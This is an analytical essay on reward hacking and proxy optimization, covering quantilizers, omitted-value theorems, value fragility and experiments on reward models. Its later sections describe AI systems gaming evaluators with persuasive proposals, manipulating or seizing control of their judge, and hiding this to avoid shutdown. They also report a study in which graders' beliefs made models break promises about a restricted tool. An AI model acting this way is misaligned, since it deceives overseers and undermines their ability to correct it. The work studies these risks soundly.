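Limiting how many times more likely each answer can become gives a guarantee that holds even with heavy tails. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, the quantilizer, in a paper summarized in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

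No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If C is any cost that is never negative, then

E_π[C] = Σ π(y)·C(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π₀(y)·C(y) = E₀[C]/q.

The expected harm of choosing from the top 1% is at most 100 times the base policy's expected harm. The proof uses only the base policy's average harm, so the bound holds however heavy the tail is, as long as that average is finite.

A KL limit alone allows much more harm than a quantilizer with the same divergence. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a trillion to at most one in ten billion. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could raise it to 18%. Selecting the best of n samples has a guarantee similar to the quantilizer's. If each sample has probability p of being a disaster, the chance that any of the n samples is one, and so the chance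 that the selected answer is, is at most n·p.

Zhang and colleagues place Rényi divergence between the two. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability rises, which is what a quantilizer limits. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits harm to σ·√(e^(D₂) − 1), where D₂ is the divergence and σ is the standard deviation of true utility under the base policy. This bound goes to zero as D₂ does and requires only finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have.

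Taylor also proved that the guarantee is the best available. *when to use quantilization* explains why: if a policy makes some answer more than 1/q times as likely, an adversary could put all the unnoticed harm on that answer. The post adds that the guarantee fails when the unnoticed effects include large benefits as well as large harms, because the two cancel and the base policy's average can look harmless. Suppose 1% of its actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden harm. A 1% quantilizer could end up choosing only the harmful ones. The bound still holds for the harm counted alone, but it allows an average of 1,000 units, 100 times the base policy's average of 10.

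The base policy also has to be safe enough that a disaster stays unlikely after optimization multiplies its probability. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, a hundredfold increase could raise that rate to 10%.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the multipliers compound. Ten decisions at q = 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times likelier, enough to raise its probability from one in a trillion to 1%. For a language model, quantilizing therefore means ranking complete answers, since a cap on each token would allow the probability of a particular long text to increase enormously. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the resulting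 policy.

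## Values the objective leaves out

The earlier examples of harm assumed that errors favour bad answers. Scarcity is one reason they might. If an objective rewards only some of the things people value, and all of them draw on the same limited resources, then even without a heavy tail, an optimizer can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the objective leaves out.

### Two goods and one budget

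Suppose a town divides a budget of 10 between roads (r) and clinics (c). Doubling spending on either one always adds the same amount of utility, so true utility is V = ln r + ln c. The town has an automated planner set the split and rewards it only for spending on roads, so the proxy reward is U = r. The planner cannot cut spending on clinics below a minimum, called the floor.

| | Roads | Clinics | Proxy reward | True utility | Error |
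|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 | −0.77 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 1.78 |
| Gain used up | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 5.23 |
| Proxy's optimum, floor of 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 | 9.91 |
| Proxy's optimum, floor of 0.001 | 9.999 | 0.001 | 10.0 | −4.61 | 14.60 |

The planner helps at first, because the town started with too few roads. True utility declines once roads get more than 5 and falls below its starting value, the reference level for harm here, once they get more than 8. How far it falls depends on the floor and on how much people need the last clinic. If true utility were √r + √c, it would be 4.24 at the start, 4.47 at the best point and 3.16 with no clinics, so the harm would have a limit.

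The error in this example cannot be independent of true utility. Moving one unit of money from clinics to roads always raises the proxy reward by 1. Past the best point, each such move also lowers true utility, so it raises the error by more than 1.

The same thing happens under a KL penalty. Suppose the base policy chooses with equal probability among nine plans, which give roads 1, 2, ..., 9 and clinics the rest. Under this policy, average true utility is 2.84, and spending on roads is uncorrelated with true utility. At β = 1, average true utility falls to 2.45, at a divergence of 1.2 nats. As β approaches zero, it approaches 2.20, the value of the plan that gives roads 9. Any amount of tilting lowers average true utility, even though no plan has an error above 6.8, because the covariance of true utility and error drops below −Var(V) as soon as tilting begins.

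### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for any number of goods. A state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute people value. True utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, along which the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The robot incurs no penalty for moving far from the starting state.

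Under their Theorem 1, if a path settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. They point out that this might not be bad, since the floor could be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is bad. It proves that two statements are equivalent:

- For every level v, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least v is compact (closed and bounded).
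- For every level v, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute, optimization ends with true utility at or below v, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough.

If the proxy repeatedly approaches its highest value and then falls back, the second statement is weaker and requires only that true utility repeatedly drop to v or arbitrarily close to it.

Compactness here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The town meets this condition if its attributes are the logarithms of spending, which have no lower bound.

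The theorem lets the floor depend on v. If the floors are fixed, the loss is finite, because true utility cannot go below its value when every attribute is at its floor. True utility can fall without bound only if some attribute the objective leaves out can too. The abstract's phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" omits this condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness that is easier to interpret. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal resource use. Compactness holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every marginal resource use stays above some positive constant, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually goes to zero.

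Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 and the other two at 1, so true utility starts at 16. It could reach 20, with all four attributes at 5, but maximizing the sum of revenue and engagement reduces diversity and well-being to zero and true utility to 14.1. The loss stops there, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The example resembles the town with square roots in that respect.

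### Improvements that cost nothing elsewhere

An obvious objection is that the conclusion is built into the model's assumptions. If more of one good always means less of another, it is unsurprising that the unrewarded goods decline. Real economies, however, allow many improvements that leave nobody worse off.

The model does allow some free improvements, because the constraint is an inequality. Suppose the town starts by spending only half its budget, 1 on roads and 4 on clinics, for a true utility of 1.39. Putting the idle 5 into roads raises true utility to 3.18 without touching the clinics. But an optimizer then keeps moving money from clinics to roads until clinic spending reaches its floor. With a floor of 0.1, true utility ends at −0.01, below the start. With a floor of 0.5, it ends at 1.56, above the start. When the town starts with this idle money, the optimizer does harm only if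 the floor is below 0.42, compared with 2 when the town starts by spending its whole budget, 2 on roads and 8 on clinics.

Growth has a similar effect. If the planner expands the budget to 1,000, true utility with a floor of 0.1 ends at 4.6, above the original 2.77. It would end below 2.77 only if the floor were below 0.016. Under the square-root utility, a budget of 18 is enough to make up for having no clinics. Theorem 2 still applies for any finite budget, but the more an AI system enlarges the budget, the more severely it must neglect the omitted good to leave people worse off than before.

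The result no longer holds if the rewarded good depends on the omitted one. Suppose healthy workers build faster, so that the most roads the town can have is 2 + 4√c − c. A planner that cares only about roads would then choose 6 for roads and 4 for clinics, however low the floor, giving a true utility of 3.18. That would be a loss for a town that began with 5 for roads and 9 for clinics, where true utility was 3.81, but a gain for one that began with 5 and 1. Theorem 2 excludes this case by requiring C to be strictly increasing, so that cutting any attribute always frees resources.

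A comment on the post *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in huge quantities without trying to. Something that nobody rewards can still be plentiful if it is a by-product of what is rewarded or a means to it. But this holds only as long as pursuing the reward still produces or requires it. For example, if machines replaced the road workers, the planner would no longer need the clinics.

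The theorem is right about what happens at the limit of optimization when goods compete, but it doesn't show how many of the things people value compete in this way. An AI system with modest power may always operate in the region where some goods can still be increased without reducing others.

### Revising the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy can be useful if someone keeps changing it. For this result, they assume that utility is concave, C is convex, and both are twice continuously differentiable.

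Regular check-ins alone guarantee nothing, because a robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before anyone reacted. In the worst case, the best policy is therefore to switch it off immediately. To avoid this, Theorem 3 assumes an efficient robot, which doesn't waste resources and cuts unmentioned attributes only to benefit named ones. If the person can name J attributes, they should name the J with the highest sensitivities and build the proxy from the true utility function, with every other attribute held at its current value. The theorem then guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any increase in the proxy is also an increase in true utility. The person has to choose a new proxy or stop the robot before the state leaves that neighbourhood.

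At the start, an extra unit of money adds utility at a rate of 0.5 if the town spends it on roads and 0.125 if it spends it on clinics, so the town should reward spending on roads. It should stop when roads and clinics each get 5 units, where the two rates are equal and utility is highest. If the town checks late, its utility will still be above the starting level as long as the planner has moved less than 6 units of money.

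With more goods, the method can get stuck early. Suppose three goods, valued in the same way, have budgets of 2, 2 and 6, and the proxy can name only one. The two scarce goods tie for the highest sensitivity, so rewarding either might only take money from the other, even though the town should be moving money out of the third. The paper's remedy is a robot that can also hold unmentioned attributes constant. The person then names the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, and the process converges to the best feasible state.

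That is a strong result, but it relies on the demanding assumption that the person knows which attributes matter most at the moment, including those that are hard to measure. If the designers of the recommender system could track community well-being that closely, they might have included it in the objective. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not interfere with their revisions.

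### When a proxy can rise while true reward falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop the resource constraint in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and ask whether changing a policy to increase the proxy reward could ever decrease the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

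Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. An omission is therefore safe in this setting if the omitted items together are worth no more than any single included item.

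That rule assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Unhackability becomes almost impossible once policies can involve chance. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true values of 1, 0.3 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 0.6 and 0, so both functions rank them in the same order. A policy that produces A with probability 0.45 and C otherwise has an average true value and an average proxy value of 0.45. Switching from that policy to B raises the proxy value to 0.6 but lowers the true value to 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies in a finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The same result holds when only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward are considered. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always a proxy that is unhackable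 without being equivalent to the true reward.

The hackability result covers far more proxies than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but it proves much less about each of them. A proxy is hackable if at least one change in behavior would raise the proxy and lower the true value. The attic-only proxy is hackable, but a robot that already cleans the bedroom and the kitchen could add the attic with no loss. If its battery lasted only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, the owner would unavoidably lose a unit of value when the robot optimized the same proxy, because all three rooms would draw on the same limited charge.

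Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that their definition counts even harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change would get a low score for doing so. They also say that nobody had rigorously established that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

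Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by whether a policy does worse than a reference policy, which is closer to harm as defined here. Their definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. Under this definition, the attic-only robot with a full battery is not reward hacking.

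### Is value fragile?

These theorems concern attributes that an objective ignores completely, but much of the argument about AI risk concerns objectives that are nearly right. The best-known claim about such objectives comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values, inherited in detail, shape it. It gives three examples of what could go wrong if a value were missing. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not their connection to anything real, might settle for the feelings alone. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out any one of several values, though not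 just any value, would remove almost all of the future's worth.

The essay mostly refers readers to other writings for its supporting argument. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one among familiar options, but strong optimization searches a much larger space. If the correlation disappears there, the highest possible score gives no information about an outcome's true value, so the outcome's expected value is that of a random point in the space.

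The argument that leaving values out of the objective leads to catastrophe has the same form as the no-gain result, but it starts from a different distribution. In both, optimization returns true utility to the average of the starting distribution. Here that distribution covers all possible arrangements of matter, nearly all of which people would find worthless. Returning to that average would be a catastrophe by most standards, whereas returning to the average of a well-behaved language model would not. The argument therefore has to assume that the search ranges over all possible arrangements of matter, which the no-gain theorems don't show.

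Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation should break down. It also applies, uncomfortably, to differences between people's values, because it sets no minimum on the size of the difference. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with life in a convincing simulation, so on Yudkowsky's view their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Anyone who would consider most other people's ideal futures fairly good has to explain why the argument fails for those people's values but succeeds for an AI's.

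Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turns this into an objection. If human values occupy a region rather than a single point, leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse in expectation than leaving it to some other person. Nobody knows how close is close enough. Grace also objects to the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples set a whole component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about small errors. A face without a nose looks wrong, but leaving out the nose is a mistake children make when drawing from memory. Image models trained on many photographs almost never make it, and Grace expects a system that learns values from many examples to make similarly small errors.

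The town example shows how omitting a value differs from misjudging its weight. Suppose the planner maximizes (1 + δ)·ln r + (1 − δ)·ln c, which gives roads slightly too much weight. The planner then spends 5(1 + δ) on roads and 5(1 − δ) on clinics.

| δ | Roads | Clinics | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.93 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
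| 1 | all but the floor | the floor | no limit as the floor goes to zero |

An error of 10% in the weights reduces the true value very little, even though the planner optimizes as hard as it can. The outcome becomes worse than the start only at δ = 0.6. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that a system maximizing the true values plus some unrelated term could still produce a good world, as long as the extra term is comparatively small. If the extra term varies by at most w across all outcomes, the true value of the chosen outcome is within w of the best. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once specified, and that defining them is the fragile step.

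A seemingly small error in a definition can have the same effect as leaving a value out. Suppose the planner has the right weights but defines a clinic slightly too loosely, so that an empty building with a sign outside gets a tenth of the credit of a real clinic. If the empty building costs a hundredth as much, money spent on empty buildings earns ten times as much credit. The planner spends about 5 on roads and 5 on empty buildings, and real clinics fall to their floor. With a floor of 0.1, true utility is about −0.7. On ordinary plans, which contain no such buildings, the planner's objective would have matched the town's exactly.

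This is also the usual reply to the analogy with faces. If an image model generates typical faces, its training has captured what faces are usually like. But a powerful optimizer would search for whatever scores highest on its learned standard, which may be nothing like a typical face. Grace's argument is strong only if the errors stay small across everything the system could bring about, not just on the examples it learned from.

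How much would people have to specify to avoid this? *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on the information that a safe reward function must contain about the designer's preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(v‖w).

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is half a standard deviation above the primordial value, which is the value of competently pursuing an uninformed goal. The divergence is between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and w. The average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried is p. With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be vastly larger, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones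 proved unattainable.

The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so feedback about one outcome gives no information about any other. Grace's case depends on the opposite assumption, that a system can generalize from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But a cluster as broad as "the town still has working clinics" would be attainable in almost any circumstances. If the reward function could capture clusters like that, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute about learning.

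In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them.

Researchers also disagree about how hard any real system would optimize. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as a claim about extreme optimization. He warns that the standard example of an AI that wants only paperclips makes fragility look more obvious than it is, since paperclips are far from human values. An AI with slightly distorted ideas of honesty and helpfulness might behave much like one with the right ideas until it optimized very hard. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, concedes that even minor flaws could matter in a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes. But he argues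 that developers don't need to build such systems, because an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

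## Search that finds the evaluator's mistakes

In most of the earlier examples, each answer's error was set in advance, and optimization only changed how often the answer appeared. A capable optimizer can also search for answers that the evaluator misjudges, and it may be able to change the evaluator itself.

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system for research proposals and a judge scores them. True utility is the good a proposal would do if the laboratory carried it out, and the error is how much the judge overrates it.

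### Choosing from what is on offer

Even choosing from a fixed list favours overrated options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value, and expect to get that value, will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment equals the average highest estimate, which is 0.85. It would be 3.2 with a thousand such options and 4.9 with a million.

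Every option here is worth the same, so nobody loses anything. An outcome is disappointing if it falls short of its estimate, but it is harmful only if it falls below the prior level. If the laboratory instead receives 100 proposals whose true utility and error are independent standard normal variables, the top score averages 3.55. Half of that is error, so the judge overrates the winner by 1.77 on average, but the winner is still 1.77 units better than the average proposal.

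Selection does harm if the least reliable estimates belong to bad options. *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article about a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten actions. All the estimates are unbiased, but their standard deviation is 2 for the five actions worth 10 each and 100 for the five worth −20 each. Picking the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about 90% of the time and yields an average value of −17, compared with −5 for picking at random. The noisy band in an earlier section did harm in the same way.

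Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards a prior expectation, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the ten actions have an average value of −5 with a standard deviation of 15, and also knows how noisy each estimate is. An estimate of 100 for a noisy action then shrinks to about −3, while an estimate of 10 for a precise one barely changes, so the decision-maker almost never chooses one of the bad actions.

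*Goodhart's Curse* objects that the remedy needs an accurate prior and accurate noise levels, and that a wide search will find any flaw in either. If the decision-maker wrongly treats the estimate for one bad action as precise, it chooses that action 37% of the time. With ten such actions, it would choose one of them 99% of the time.

The article makes a similar point about an AI that treats its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want. Learning doesn't fix mistakes the developers made in defining human values, even though it corrects the AI's own mistakes about that definition. Suppose the developers define human values in terms of human brains, but get the definition slightly wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it takes a shout of "stop" as evidence about its target. Once it scans a brain and works out that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, it is no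 longer uncertain about the target, so the shouting has no effect.

*Goodhart's Curse* also says that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. The covariance condition gives an answer for exponential tilting, but using it requires knowing how errors depend on true utility far from the base policy.

### Looking for proposals that fool the judge

In the earlier models with independent errors, a mistaken high score was equally likely at any level of quality. A wide search can change that even if the judge is unbiased, because a judge who sees the same proposal again will usually make the same mistake.

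Suppose the AI usually produces one of 1,000 ordinary proposals, each equally often, but one time in a thousand it produces one of a billion strange ones. Every proposal has a fixed score, drawn from the same distribution regardless of its quality. The laboratory asks for many proposals and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Proposals requested | Different ordinary ones | Different strange ones | Chance that a strange one wins |
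|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 630 | about 1 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

After ten thousand requests, nearly every ordinary proposal has appeared, and repeats don't score any higher, but new strange proposals keep appearing. Almost all of the very highest scores therefore belong to strange proposals, so the independence guarantee no longer helps.

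If the strange proposals are worth 0, like the ordinary ones, average true utility stays at 0 however wide the search. If they are worth −10, average true utility falls from −0.01 for a single request to −5 for a million and nearly −10 for a billion.

An AI can search more efficiently by revising one proposal and keeping whatever changes raise its score. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between substance and persuasion. Spending s units on substance adds 2√s to both true utility and the score, while each unit spent on persuasion adds k to the score alone. The AI gets the highest score by spending 1/k² units on substance, which gives a true utility of 2/k, or 4 when k is 0.5, 2 when k is 1, and 0.2 when k is 10. As the AI gets better at persuasion, the true utility of its proposal falls toward 0, its value before any effort.

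The true gain is again zero, this time without heavy-tailed noise. Fooling the judge does no harm here beyond the effort wasted on a worthless idea. It would do further harm only if the winning proposals were themselves damaging, for example if their persuasive passages hid a safety risk that the judge would otherwise have caught. If k is 1, the AI puts 99 units into persuasion, so true utility drops below 0 once each of those units does more than about 0.02 units of damage.

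### Acting on the judge

An AI with access to the judge could raise its scores without changing its proposals. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who alters grades. If an AI gave itself top marks and went on writing the same proposals, true utility would stay at the prior level. But the AI would no longer need good proposals to score well, so their quality could fall.

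Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent that uses the evaluator's errors for its own ends. In a simplified version set in the laboratory, suppose half of all possible proposals would give the AI more control over the laboratory's computers. Half of those proposals are persuasive, and so are half of the rest. The AI submits only persuasive proposals that would give it control and unpersuasive ones that would not. If it submits equal numbers of each, half would still give it control, so the collection looks balanced. The judge then chooses the persuasive proposals, all of which would give the AI control.

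The AI has arranged for the judge's mistakes to match its goals, although the judge is no easier to persuade than before. Whether this harms the laboratory depends on how the AI uses the resulting control.

People who discover false scores would normally repair the judge or switch the AI off. An agent that cares about its future scores therefore has a reason to hide the manipulation or take away people's access. If it succeeds, the harm could be much greater than that of one bad proposal, because people could no longer catch later mistakes. The agent would need both a motive that extends beyond the present task and the ability to keep people from intervening.

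Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward in the current episode (the task it is doing now). Such an AI would gain little from permanent control of its evaluator. But Redwood Research warns that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. An AI with an unrelated goal might also take over the evaluator to stop further training from changing that goal.

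### A theorem about unlimited search

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies an optimizer whose search has no limits. The designer's true reward function gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a proxy function. The agent has the exact probability of each outcome under every policy. Both reward functions are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome. The paper contrasts them with deontological objectives, which evaluate actions directly, as in training an AI to imitate people.

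The main theorem is the lower bound, given earlier, on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to avoid catastrophe. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that the range of results the agent could bring about is independent of the designer's preferences.

A special case in the paper shows where the bound comes from. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Outcomes can be sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which group that is, but the agent knows and brings about the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about the designer's preferences, this outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. Raising that to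 50% takes at least 4 bits of information about the group. Because any group might be the attainable one, the designer needs 4 bits for each, or 4 million in total.

This explains the earlier figure of half a megabyte, which is 4 million bits. A human judgement about which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so a reward model would need at least 4 million such comparisons. That is a lot of work but not impossible. The paper's claim that the amount would be prohibitive is based on its much larger estimates for real environments.

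The conclusion depends heavily on what fraction of attainable outcomes are safe. If 30% were safe instead of 0.1%, the bound would fall from 4 million bits to about 126,000. If half were safe, it would be zero. If an agent could rearrange the whole world, people might well find most of the attainable outcomes worthless, which is a premise of the argument for fragile values. A much larger share would be safe if the agent could only edit a website. People can also put the worst outcomes out of an agent's reach, which would violate the assumption that the range of attainable outcomes is independent of their preferences.

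The bound also depends on the proxy being fixed in advance. If the designer could wait until the agent had discovered which group was attainable and then answer questions only about that group, the lower bound in the special case would fall from 4 million bits to 4. The paper suggests learning preferences continually, for example by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. But the agent would have to ask before acting and describe the outcomes honestly. If it could get approval by misleading the designer, the problem of the persuasive proposal would return.

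The theorem also assumes full optimization, by an agent that has considered everything it could do. This corresponds to a search beyond the last row of the table of strange proposals. In that table, a search through a thousand proposals almost always ended with an ordinary one, even though the scores were unrelated to quality. The theorem gives no estimate of how much search a real system could do before the danger began.

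Goldilocks' Law, the paper's result about limited optimization, is the earlier finding that under a strong enough KL penalty, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policies. This follows from the covariance condition, because a weak positive covariance, which requires very little information, is enough to make true reward start rising.

The gain may also be very small. Suppose one of two such policies turns out to be worth 1 and the other 0. A proxy that identifies the better one 51% of the time contains about 0.0003 bits of information about which is better, and optimizing it raises expected true reward from 0.5 to at most 0.51. The theorem proves only that some suitable proxy and penalty exist, although the paper's abstract states that limiting capabilities the right amount "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain, show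 that a particular reward model is suitable, or specify when a developer should stop optimizing.

### Do trained systems look for mistakes?

These results assume an agent that maximizes its proxy, and training may not produce one. In 2022 an alignment researcher argued that in the usual methods of training neural networks, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which is different from giving the network a goal of getting more reward. If a robot receives reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognizing and carrying trash. The robot may later learn that a button triggers the reward, but it has no habit of seeking that button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could turn it into a robot that no longer cleans. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

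The same researcher was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an AI as capable as the one it was judging. So they agreed that a determined search would find the evaluator's mistakes, but thought that developers could avoid creating an agent that wanted to search for them. A child who wants his mother to believe that he works hard has a reason to deceive her, but a child who wants to work hard doesn't, even though his own judgement is just as fallible. The second child can compare a few plans and choose the best without looking for the plan that would impress him most.

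If this is right, an AI that cares about useful research has no motive to look for persuasive nonsense. Training could still teach it to write some, because a passage that fooled the judge by accident would earn a high score. Training would then strengthen the tendency to write such passages, whether or not the AI cared about scores. The argument is therefore strongest against expecting an AI to search deliberately for its evaluator's errors or take control of the evaluator, and much weaker against expecting training itself to find and reinforce errors.

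Critics also doubted that training would leave agents indifferent to reward. One argued that a system that understood the world well would score higher by choosing the actions it expected to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training would tend to favour that strategy. The researcher answered that many motives can produce equally high scores, and that training cannot reinforce behaviour the agent never tries. A theorem about optimal policies cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which policies training finds.

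Language models weaken the original argument's assumption that an agent would not think about reward early in training. *Demand characteristics*, a forum post, compares language models to people in a psychology experiment who guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly. Models are trained on text about reward models and alignment tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about what the evaluator will reward, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. The researcher later conceded that the 2022 argument had overlooked this and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that values the reward signal above completing its tasks and tries to tamper with that signal.

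Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies followed the grader, they would write in different styles, and the size of the difference would measure how much the grader's preference outweighed the other authority's.

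Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. To check the method, they also tested an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. On one coding style, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

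These results count against the view that training leaves models indifferent to their evaluators. They don't show that models search for an evaluator's mistakes, because the documents told them what the grader preferred. Following a grader's coding preferences is also harmless. Two further tests came closer to harm. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected its honesty far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. Such a model may keep its promises when it expects a grader to reward honesty but break them when it believes the grader rewards only finished work.

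## What experiments show about declines and harm

The theorems leave it to experiments to determine whether the errors of real reward models have heavy tails, and whether strong optimization makes a model worse than it was at the start or only worse than it was at its best. Most published tests suggest light tails, and far more experiments report a decline from a peak than a fall below the starting point.

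### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by a Llama chat model.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. For these scores, the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail heaviness, gave about 0.20 at the upper end. Taken at face value, 0.20 means a tail probability that falls as the fifth power of the score. But the Hill estimator is also positive for light-tailed samples, and here it fluctuated with the cutoff. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text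 because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

Random samples of this size would probably miss very rare answers, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores directly, repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, their best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. As mentioned earlier, producing this sequence 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats. With that many nats, a policy could instead give only the top one in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary answers, which would raise the average score much more. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might still find something worse.

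These tests measured the score rather than its error. If rare disasters get average scores, the errors can be heavy-tailed, and a histogram of the scores would not show it.

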